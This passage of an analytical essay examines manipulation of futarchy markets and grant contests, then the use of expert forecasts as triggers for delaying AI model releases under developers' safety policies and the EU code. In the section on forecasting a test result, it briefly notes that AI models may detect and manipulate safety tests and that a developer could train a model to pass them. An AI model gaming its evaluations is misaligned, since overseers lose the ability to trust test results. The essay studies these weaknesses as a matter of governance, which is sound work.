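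Later, traders rejected a proposal from MetaDAO's own team to sell $6 million of META to two venture capital firms. By then there were many more META tokens, each worth much less, and The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reports that the proposed price of about $4.08 was 30% to 40% below the market price. Pine Analytics, in *The Bull Case for $META*, says that attempts to buy tokens below the market price have usually failed. The article makes a case for investing in META, but this claim fits the examples above. Such proposals are also much easier to judge than requests for money to do vaguely described work, because anyone can compare the offered price with the market price.

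The rules have changed since Hawkins's attempt, partly because too few people were trading. At first, traders could deal only with others who had posted offers. Hanson suggested adding an automated market maker, and proposers must now ensure it has enough money to trade with. The newer version also handles ordinary trading in the token.

This ensures that people can always trade, but it doesn't by itself make a false price expensive to create. Suppose the market maker holds $100,000 and META worth the same amount, and uses a common formula that keeps the product of the two quantities constant. A trader can then raise the price by 3% with about $1,490, and she overpays by only $22. She needs much more money only if other people keep selling to her over the three days and she has to keep buying to hold the price up.

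### The argument for a gatekeeper

In an ordinary DAO, someone who acquires 51% of the tokens can vote to pay himself everything in the treasury. Proph3t argues that futarchy prevents this because a proposal's supporters have to buy out its opponents for more than the opponents think the token is worth. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, posted on the Ethereum research forum in 2026, disputes this. In its examples, all hypothetical, a token is worth $1 if a proposal fails, and the proposer has to hold the pass price at $1.02.

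Suppose a consultant asks for $1 million for work the DAO doesn't need, and paying her would reduce the token's value to 98 cents. She overpays by 4 cents for each pass token she buys, so other traders would have to sell her more than 25 million tokens before she lost money. If they sell her 10 million, she overpays by $400,000 in total to get $1 million. The forum analysis argues that many holders wouldn't sell, because they want to keep their tokens and an extra 4 cents isn't enough to change their minds.

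Proph3t would presumably answer that holders don't have to leave. A holder can sell at $1.02 and buy back at 98 cents once the proposal has passed, as Hawkins's opponents planned to do. But if the token rises in the meantime for some other reason, as META did when Pantera appeared, she will have to pay more to buy back. The attack therefore depends on how many holders would take that risk for a 4% gain, which nobody has measured. Letting people sell tokens they don't own would bring in more opponents, but they would face the same risk.

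A proposer can deter opponents by leaving out important details. Suppose she asks for $750,000 for a trading arrangement that is really worth $150,000, and says that the other company's name and the terms must stay secret until the DAO approves it. A sceptic thinks there is a 60% chance that the deal is bad. If he sells a million pass tokens at $1.02, he will gain $26,000 if he is right but lose $60,000 if the secret terms are excellent. On average he would lose $8,400, so he doesn't sell, even though he thinks the deal is probably bad. Missing details aren't a clear sign of a bad proposal, because someone with a good one might also hide the details, buy pass tokens cheaply and reveal them later.

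Even a useful proposal can fail if the proposer does the work only when not doing it would lose her more money. Suppose she asks for $300,000 to arrange a partnership that would cost her $180,000 to deliver, and the terms don't oblige her to deliver it. Without the partnership, the token would be worth 99 cents, so she would lose 3 cents on each token she bought to hold the price at $1.02. If traders sell her 4 million tokens, she loses $120,000 on them, which is less than the work would cost, so she doesn't do it. If they sell her 10 million, she would lose $300,000, so she does the work, and the tokens turn out to be worth what she paid. Her cost never exceeds $180,000, however many tokens other traders sell her.

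The timing of a proposal can also help it pass. In another example, a DAO considers a $600,000 marketing campaign that has a 20% chance of including a promotion with a major exchange. The campaign is worth $1.2 million with the promotion and $100,000 without it, so on average the DAO would lose $280,000. But if the news will come out during trading, traders may price the pass tokens as if the promotion were certain, because they expect the proposal to fail otherwise. This is decision selection bias, and a proposer can create it on purpose by scheduling trading to overlap with the news. According to the analysis, its simple calculation exaggerates the effect, since the bias would also let some campaigns pass without the promotion.

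### Attacks on the fail price

Proposers can also manipulate the fail market. A contributor to *Practical Futarchy Setup*, an older discussion on the same forum, pointed out that someone who lowers only the fail price may face no risk, because her trades there are cancelled if the proposal passes. The solar trader lost no money by lying about wind for the same reason. Hawkins chose the more expensive method, since buying pass tokens to get a proposal through costs money when it passes, and selling fail tokens too cheaply does so only if the proposal fails.

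Someone can lower the fail price by making a threat, without trading. Suppose a company that supplies a DAO's markets with money asks for $500,000 to renew an arrangement worth $100,000. Paying that much would lower the token to 99 cents. The company threatens to leave if the DAO refuses, which would lower the token to 96.5 cents. The pass price then needs to be only 98.4 cents, so the proposal passes even though both prices are correct. The DAO would do better with a known policy of refusing threats, but its rule is to compare the two prices each time.

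The forum analysis suggests defences such as enforceable contracts, short selling and making some decisions at random. It also proposes having someone reject vague proposals and threats before trading starts. That person could let their own harmful proposals through and block proposals from others. The author admits there may be a better solution, but doesn't know of one that deals with all five attacks.

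A defender replied on the forum that traders would punish these proposals more than the examples assume. He described a developer who asked the Kleros cooperative to hire him at an inflated rate. The direct loss might have been 1% or 2% of the token's value, but the defender would have priced the token 5% to 10% lower if the proposal passed, because it would have meant that people could get hired through politics. In the consultant's case, if the token would be worth 93 cents after her proposal passed, instead of 98, she would overpay by 9 cents a token, and sales of about 11 million tokens would be enough to stop her.

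The author answered that one bad payment doesn't have to lead to another, since the next proposal faces the same 2% test. The payment may only show that the DAO was already easy to exploit. The defender said that this was reason enough to mark the token down. The author agreed that the markdown offers some protection, but noted that it relies on the same selection bias that other proposers can exploit, and that many holders might still prefer to keep their tokens. Even with the larger discount, the consultant would profit if only 10 million tokens came up for sale. But a discount that large would probably bring out more sellers. The two sides therefore disagree about how holders behave, and MetaDAO's rejected token sales don't show which side is right.

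### Optimism's contest for grants

Optimism runs a group of connected blockchains, called the Superchain, on top of Ethereum. In March 2025 it used conditional markets to choose five projects that would each receive 100,000 of its OP tokens. Its Grants Council, a committee that normally makes such choices, also picked five from the same list of 22. Optimism asked forecasters how much a grant recipient's total value locked, the dollar value of the assets users had deposited with the project, would increase over the 84 days from 20 March to 12 June.

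Forecasters used play money, and people with a record in Optimism's governance received more of it. For each project, they could buy UP tokens if they thought the current estimate was too low, or DOWN tokens if they thought it was too high. The average price over the last 24 hours decided the ranking. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 people made 5,898 trades, after the organisers had removed 4,122 suspected bots. Nearly nine in ten of these traders were new to Optimism's governance.

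| Project | Market's rank | Market's forecast of growth | Council's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | 1 | $59 million | 2 |
| SuperForm | 2 | $48 million | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | 3 | $47 million | 6 |
| Avantis | 4 | $44 million | Below 10 |
| Polynomial | 5 | $41.2 million | Below 10 |
| Silo | 6 | $41.2 million | 8 |
| Extra Finance | 7 | $39.7 million | 1 |
| Reservoir | 8 | $38.8 million | 5 |
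| Gyroscope | 10 | $37.4 million | 4 |

The forecasts for the market's five winners add up to $239 million of growth. The winners grew by about $31 million, according to a comment on the findings, and Optimism says the forecasts were about $200 million too high. Rocket Pool, the favourite, didn't grow at all. Every estimate started at $50 million, and Optimism suspects that forecasters stayed too close to that figure.

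Silo narrowly missed the market's top five. In the prices behind the table, it was about $36,000 behind Polynomial, while the average forecast for a winner was wrong by about $40 million. A ranking can be useful even when all the forecasts are too high, but a gap that small does not show which project is better. Silo then received a grant from the council, which skipped projects that the market had already funded.

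### Who had a reason to push

The prizes for forecasting were small compared with the grants. Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025) lists a total of 10,000 OP, with 3,000 for first place and nothing for anyone below 30th. An applicant's employee could earn at most 3,000 OP by forecasting well, but could help her employer win 100,000. Forecasters who had no chance of finishing in the top 30 gave up no prize money by backing a favourite project.

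Moving the ranking was easy too. One participant wrote on Optimism's forum that, with 100 units of play money, he had felt like a "whale", a trader big enough to move the market. He once hesitated to sell because it would have changed the top five, and he noted that others had started with 500 units. Another group of participants complained that teams could easily coordinate in favour of their own projects. Optimism says that strategic trading may have distorted the forecasts, but its published findings don't show who traded on which project. Applicants therefore had a reason and a way to manipulate the ranking, but nobody has shown that any of them did.

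Play money and a common starting figure could explain the high forecasts without any manipulation. The forecasts were also higher than the projects' own estimates, so the applicants' public claims can't explain all of the excess.

### Market against committee

The market's five choices grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's. The difference came mainly from Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. Both lists included Rocket Pool and SuperForm, so the comparison depends on the other three projects on each. The market's choices included the two projects that grew most and the one that did worst.

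A council member objected on the forum that the council had seen little more than a list of project names, without details of how each would spend its grant, and had left some of its own choices blank. The Optimism Foundation replied that the council had been free to collect applications as it usually does. In *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, the council's side also argued that growth in deposits is a poor measure of a good grant. The council had marked Beets down for using OP inefficiently, yet the comparison counted Beets as a success for the market. The document's writer, who had to draw up the council's next budget, thought the Foundation should pay for such experiments instead.

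This objection points to a deeper problem with the question, which is that forecasters estimated how much each project would grow with a grant but not how much it would grow without one. A project that was already growing fast could therefore win even if the grant made no difference to it. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* looked for the grants' effect by comparing projects just above and just below the cut-off, where the near-tie between Polynomial and Silo makes the choice almost random. The market's winners at first seemed to grow more, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for each project's earlier growth. The analysis could easily have missed a real effect, because it covered only five winners and 17 other projects, and five of those 17 had grants from the council.

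Optimism could observe how unfunded projects did without a grant but not how they would have done with one, so it can't tell whether Sushiswap, which the market ranked ninth and nobody funded, would have made better use of a grant than Avantis did. MetaDAO knows even less. It can observe only one token price after each decision, so it can never compare the actual price difference between passing and failing a proposal with the difference traders forecast.

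In July 2025, the Uniswap Foundation ran a similar contest with real money instead of Optimism's play money. Four lending projects competed for $100,000. The foundation asked a better question than Optimism had, because traders forecast each project's deposits both with and without the grant. Geer (2025) reports that 29 forecasters traded more than $70,000 and that Morpho won because its two forecasts were furthest apart. Morpho's deposits then averaged $207 million over 30 days, 11.8% more than traders had forecast with the grant. Because Morpho received the grant, nobody can check the forecast without it, which mattered just as much to the result.

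Using the gap between two forecasts to award grants also lets applicants cheat at little financial risk. A supporter can trade to lower the forecast of her project's growth without a grant, and if the project wins one, those trades are void and she loses nothing. Geer doesn't report that anyone did this, but says that future markets need stronger protection against insiders' bias.

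## Forecasts as triggers in commitments on AI

Market prices determine which decisions MetaDAO's software carries out. No AI developer or government appears to have committed itself to acting on a pooled forecast in this way. Developers have promised to take precautions when their models become dangerous enough, but each developer judges for itself when that has happened. Some of these judgements are forecasts, and the company that makes them usually has money at stake.

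### What developers have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from the company's AI models. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic will consider this threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation.

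Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, extra computing power and better algorithms together produce a 9-fold improvement in a normal year, so double the rate would be about 81-fold. The company has to compare current progress with both the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI and the progress it would expect now without that help. Suppose the first figure is 9-fold and the company measures a 90-fold improvement. That crosses the threshold, unless the company estimates that progress without AI would have been 10-fold, which would raise the threshold to 100-fold. Nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without AI, so nobody can later prove the estimate wrong.

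Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on risks and releases. If they decide that a model has crossed the threshold, an outside reviewer must examine the company's risk report whenever the public version leaves out important information. The company also promises to delay the model, but only in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model and it can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong protections that Anthropic hasn't matched. The first promise depends on another forecast, since the company can proceed if it believes a rival is close behind.

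Many people thought earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were stricter than they were. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who led the rewrite says it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic would pause on its own under some conditions, and that the company was responsible for that impression. The post defends the change partly on the grounds that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. Anthropic now also publishes a list of safety goals, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company calls them "no hard commitments".

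OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties the safeguards a model needs to its level of capability. The company won't release a model that reaches the High level until safeguards reduce the risk enough. A model that reaches the Critical level needs such safeguards even during development. A group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends which safeguards to use.

OpenAI first applied the Critical label in 2026, to its GPT-6 Astra model. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that internal tests and expert assessments had left it unable to rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity. On 18 August it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this evidence and a recent security incident had made work on safeguards more urgent. It also paused some training for two weeks.

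On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release with stronger protections. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that these protections might sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

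OpenAI therefore gave its flagship model its most serious label, which is some evidence that a developer will report bad news about a product it wants to sell. But the label did not stop the model from going on sale that week, so this case is weak evidence of what a company would do if the label meant waiting six months.

### The forecasts that Europe asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that can help developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Each signatory sorts the most serious risks from its models into tiers, then must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on aggregate forecasts and surveys produced with other developers.

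This is the closest any of these documents comes to using a pooled forecast, but the code doesn't require a company to take any particular action if the forecast reaches a certain figure. Under a separate rule, a company may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and must act if it can foresee that they soon won't be. The company sets its own standard for acceptable risk, and may express its risk estimate as a word, such as "moderate".

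| Commitment | What someone has to judge | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | Whether AI could replace its researchers, or has doubled the pace of progress or is expected to | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Outside review of heavily edited reports, and delay in two situations |
| OpenAI, High | Whether a model has reached a level of capability | OpenAI | No release without sufficient safeguards |
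| OpenAI, Critical | Whether it has reached a higher level | OpenAI | Safeguards during development too |
| EU code, acceptable risk | Whether the risks are acceptable | The developer | No release, or a restricted one, until they are |
| EU code, timelines | When a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | The developer, which may use pooled forecasts | No set action |

In every row, the company that makes the judgement would also pay for any delay. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a signatory must assign separate responsibilities for owning, overseeing and monitoring a risk, and for providing assurance about it. That may stop one executive from both taking a risk and checking it, but everyone who holds these responsibilities still answers to the same company.

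Some companies' policies also contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which may let a company go ahead because a competitor has already released something unsafe. At a July 2026 meeting with signatories, the EU's AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. At Anthropic, the board and a separate trust must approve a risk report if this kind of argument plays a major role in the decision.

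### Outside evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". As reported, none of these pledges makes a release depend on a forecast.

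An evaluator inside the company could still make its judgements harder to distort, by seeing whether staff ran a test properly or left out an unfavourable result. How much this helps depends on who can remove the evaluator. Under the EU code, signatories may not retaliate against outside evaluators who test their models after release and follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent evaluators should be, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for advice on embedded evaluations.

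### Bets by laboratory staff

In one confirmed case of laboratory staff betting on inside information, OpenAI dismissed the employee Semafor mentioned. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a report in *Wired*, says that the executive Fidji Simo told staff about the dismissal in an internal message. She wrote that the employee had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets" and gave Polymarket as an example. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* adds that the dismissal followed an internal investigation.

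OpenAI has not revealed the employee's name or trades, so outsiders can't tell whether the bets were about a new model or other company business. Nothing suggests that the employee tried to change what the company did. But if a forecast decided when a model came out, anyone who could influence the forecast could also bet on the release date.

### A six-month delay at 20%

Suppose a developer agrees to let an independent panel of twenty experts decide whether it must delay its next model. Each expert estimates the chance that, if the developer releases the model now, someone will use it within a year for a cyberattack that causes at least $1 billion in damage. If the average estimate exceeds 20%, the developer must delay the release by six months.

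The question has to include the words "if the company releases the model now". Otherwise a high forecast could prevent the attack and so turn out wrong, as with the bank that the government rescues.

In May 2026 Anthropic said its revenue was running at over $47 billion a year, or about $3.9 billion a month. A company of that size would keep most of its revenue during a delay, because it would still be selling its existing models. But a 5% drop in revenue for six months would still amount to about $1.2 billion.

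No forecasting prize comes close to what the developer would gain. Suppose a panel of twenty pays its members $1,000 per unit of Brier score, as in the first example, and every member believes the chance is 22%. Two members who want the model released can bring the average down to 20% by reporting 2% each, and each expects to lose $40 by doing so. For their lies to cost as much as the developer would gain, the panel would have to pay almost $15 billion per unit.

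A market would have the same problem. Suppose traders can buy a contract that pays $1 if the attack happens and is refunded if the release is delayed. The developer could hold the price at 20 cents by selling contracts worth 22 cents, for an expected loss of 2 cents on each. It could sell almost 60 billion of them before its expected loss exceeded the cost of the delay. Honest traders would need nearly $12 billion to buy that many.

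The developer can influence experts without bribing them, by offering research grants, consulting work or early access to its models. It also controls much of the evidence. If it ran ten tests and showed the panel only the six with reassuring results, twenty honest people could give a forecast that was far too low. The panel could guard against this by treating a missing result as a bad one, but only if it knew which tests the developer had run, for example from an embedded evaluator.

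### The case of a forecast that is too high

Other people would gain by raising the forecast. Some may think AI is moving so fast that any delay would justify a small lie. Competitors would gain about $600 million if they picked up half of the revenue that the developer lost.

These people have less money to spend than the developer, but the rule makes their task easier because, when the honest forecast is near 20%, a member can report up to about 80 points above it but only about 20 below. The table shows how far a few members could shift the decision if they reported 100% or 0% and the others were honest.

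| Members who lie | Can trigger a delay if the others' forecast is above about | Can prevent a delay if the others' forecast is at most about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 21.1% |
| 2 | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 23.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 25.0% |

Four members who reported 100% could delay a model that everyone else considered almost harmless. The panel could prevent this by using the median.

Even if the panel used the median, a delay would remove the outcome needed to score the forecasts. If two members lower the average and the company releases the model, the panel eventually finds out whether an attack happened and can score them. But nobody finds out what an immediate release would have done when a member lies to raise the average and the release is delayed, so scoring can't penalize her.

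The panel could instead score its members on what happens after the delayed release. But by then the company may have improved its safeguards, and banks and hospitals may have fixed their software. If no attack followed, the forecast might have been too high, or the delay might have worked.

Even with a perfect record of outcomes, detecting a panel's bias would take a long time. Suppose its forecasts average 22% when the true figure is 18%. Distinguishing that four-point gap from chance with reasonable confidence would take about 400 releases. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assume that the rules for the riskiest models would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. If each company released four models a year, reaching 400 releases would take between 7 and 20 years.

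Even if everyone is honest, the rule is flawed because it is based on how dangerous a model is, not on how much a delay would reduce the danger. One model might have a 25% chance of causing the attack if released now and 24% if released in six months. Another might have a 15% chance now but only 5% in six months, once software companies have fixed the flaws it can find. The rule would delay the first and release the second. The panel could forecast the risk with and without a delay, but it could check at most one of the two forecasts against what happens.

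### Forecasting a test result

The panel could instead forecast something that people will observe whether or not the release is delayed. Suppose an independent laboratory will test whether the model can carry out a simulated attack despite its safeguards. The organisers believe that a model has a 30% chance of causing the real attack if it succeeds in the simulation and a 10% chance if it doesn't. A 50% chance of success in the simulation corresponds to a 20% risk of the real attack, so the release is delayed if the panel's average forecast for the test exceeds 50%.

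This makes manipulation harder. An honest risk estimate of 18% now corresponds to a 40% forecast for the test. A single member who reported 100% would raise the average only to 43%. Triggering the delay would take four members, each reporting just over 90%. They would expect to lose $250 each at the earlier rate, and the panel could always score them because the test goes ahead regardless. Four members would also have to lie to prevent a delay if the honest forecast was 60%, so the rule no longer favours one side.

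But the dispute would then be over the figures of 30% and 10%. If the developer persuaded the organisers to use 25% and 8%, the release would have to wait only if the average exceeded 71%. Nobody could check those figures without seeing many releases, and no scoring rule would penalise the experts who supplied them.

The developer could also try to change the result, for example by training the model to refuse requests that resembled the test. According to Anthropic's policy, AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. As with any proxy, members would have no reason to share news that the test couldn't reflect, such as a criminal group's plan to use the model.

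A simpler objection is that if the laboratory can finish the test before the planned release, the company can wait for the result and doesn't need a forecast of it.

### Shorter delays for smaller risks

A graded rule would make a small lie less damaging. Suppose a forecast of 10% or below causes no delay, and the delay then grows steadily to six months at 30%. Each percentage point in that range adds about nine days. Raising the average from 19.9% to 20.1% would then delay the model by about two more days, instead of the six months it adds under the original rule.

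A graded rule limits the harm from each lie much better than it prevents lying, because the developer would still have a strong reason to lower the forecast. At the same 5% loss of revenue, each point is worth about $59 million to the developer. A single member would have to lower her own forecast by 20 points to move the average by one, and the panel would have to pay about $1.5 billion per unit for that lie to cost as much as the developer would gain. The developer would also have this incentive whenever the forecast was between 10% and 30%, not just near 20%.

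The company could also vary who gets the model instead of when. The EU code lists staged access, starting with vetted users, as a possible safeguard, and OpenAI restricts access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools. A limited release hurts the developer less than a full delay, so the developer has less reason to manipulate the forecast. It also gives the panel some results to learn from. But vetted users are less likely to misuse a model, so a trial without incidents is weak evidence of what would happen if anyone could use it.

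### Who sits on the panel

Experts on AI risk often own shares in AI companies, receive research money from them, or work for groups that campaign for slower development. The panel could require its members to disclose these ties and forbid them to bet on release dates. A member who stood to receive $50,000 from a Polymarket bet if the model came out by June would hardly care about losing $40.

Anthropic's rules for its outside reviewers offer a starting point. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their managers can't have a financial interest in the company. Those people and their managers also can't live with, be related to or be in a romantic relationship with anyone who works there. Reviewers shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income, but an organisation that earned half its income from AI companies might meet that rule and still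 be afraid of losing them as clients. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, although its trust has to approve them.

Choosing members for their opinions would be harder to prevent, as drug and vaccine committees show. Suppose half of the qualified experts sincerely put the risk at 10% and the other half put it at 35%. A panel of 20 with eight of the more worried experts would have an average of exactly 20%, so the release would go ahead. With nine, the average would be 21.25% and the release would wait. The choice of a single member could therefore change a decision worth $1.2 billion to the developer.

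Drawing the members by lot would take this power away from the organiser, but the outcome would depend heavily on chance. A panel of 20 drawn from these experts would delay the release about 75% of the time, and a panel of 100 about 97% of the time, which is close to what the average opinion of all the experts would imply. Larger panels are expensive, though, and each extra member who sees confidential test results could leak them or bet on them.

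The experts who led the drafting of the EU code also suggested that the AI Office create a unit to study where AI development is heading. Such a unit could supply a forecast that doesn't come from the developers. It wouldn't lose revenue from a delay, but a minister who wanted to attract AI companies might still prefer a low forecast.

### A lottery for audits

If an AI developer used a lottery to decide on releases, like the energy company's lottery for projects, it would sometimes release a model that the panel thought was dangerous. With a 5% lottery, it would release one in twenty of the models it should have held back, which few people would accept to improve a scoring system.

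The organisers could instead use the lottery to choose which models get an extra audit, so that nobody would have to release a dangerous model to check a forecast. The panel would forecast whether a thorough audit would find a dangerous ability. Every model with a forecast above 20% would get the audit, along with a quarter of the others, chosen at random. The organisers would multiply the scores for the randomly chosen models by four to make up for their smaller chance of an audit.

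Two members who each reported 2% to get a model released might now face an audit that proved them wrong. But lying by 20 points would still cost a member only $40 on average. The lottery makes the forecasts checkable, which helps expose a biased panel over time, but it doesn't reduce the developer's stake.

If the rule covered only a few dozen models a year, the organisers might do better to audit all of them. A lottery would become more useful if the number grew, and the code's lead drafters warned that the EU's threshold, based on the computing power used in training, could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

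The EU code already requires developers to give the AI Office at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, and more if it asks. If 10% of the records showed that staff ran a test badly, five random records would include at least one of these 41% of the time, and thirty would do so 96% of the time. This only works if the developer, which supplies the records, chooses them at random.

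### The case for measuring instead

Each of these safeguards helps with part of the problem, but none can make honest forecasting worth more to a developer than an early release. Boutilier's compensation rule would pay the developer enough to offset its stake in the decision, which could cost more than a billion dollars for one model. A threshold based on what a model can already do avoids some of the difficulty.

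A test result is easier to check than a forecast. Another team can repeat the test on the same model, whether or not the company has released it. If a company falsely says that its model failed to break into a network, an investigator may be able to find a record of the break-in. But nobody can prove that an expert who forecasts a 2% chance of an attack really believed the chance was 22%.

This makes it possible to punish a false report directly. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained powers to enforce the rules for these models, and later that month it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered safety, security and independent evaluations. Companies can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers, and the office can test a model itself if the answers don't give it enough information.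 A fine for lying about a test can be much larger than the loss from a bad Brier score, and it can be imposed before a disaster happens.

Measurement can also be quick. OpenAI took 25 days to go from saying that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in Astra to saying that the model had them. It didn't need to know whether someone would use the model in an attack, or wait for certainty before it took precautions.

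The developer can still distort a measurement by giving the model too little time or too few tools, so that it does worse in the test than it would for a determined attacker. The EU code asks companies to leave a safety margin for this. A company can also rewrite the threshold. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April and again in July 2026, saying that the definition had proved difficult to put into practice. The July version clarifies that AI does not cross the threshold if it only maintains a pace of progress that would otherwise have slowed. There may be good reasons for such changes, but a company that can redefine the threshold can avoid crossing it without manipulating the result.

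Fixing the tests in advance would prevent some of this, but tests go out of date. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they might miss new risks and its most accurate tests changed too often. As a compromise, a company could fix the threshold and let outside evaluators choose the tests. The company would then have less control over the result, and the evaluators could replace a test once a model had learned to pass it.

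A measured threshold can also trigger action too late. A company can't test a model until it has built at least part of it, and by then somebody may be able to steal it. Better security can take many months to put in place. The EU code's forecasts of when a model will reach the next tier could help here. A company might promise to begin the security work once a pooled forecast gave more than a 20% chance of reaching that tier within a year, and still rely on tests to decide whether to release the model.

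That would be a safer use for a forecast. If the early security work cost $50 million, the developer would gain about one twenty-fourth as much from a false forecast as it would from avoiding the $1.2 billion delay. Starting the work wouldn't usually stop the developer from building the model, so the panel could later see whether the model had reached the tier and score everyone's forecasts. Some developers might still say the tier was far away to put off the expense, and others might try to impress investors by saying it was close, but the panel would find out within a year which of them had been wrong.
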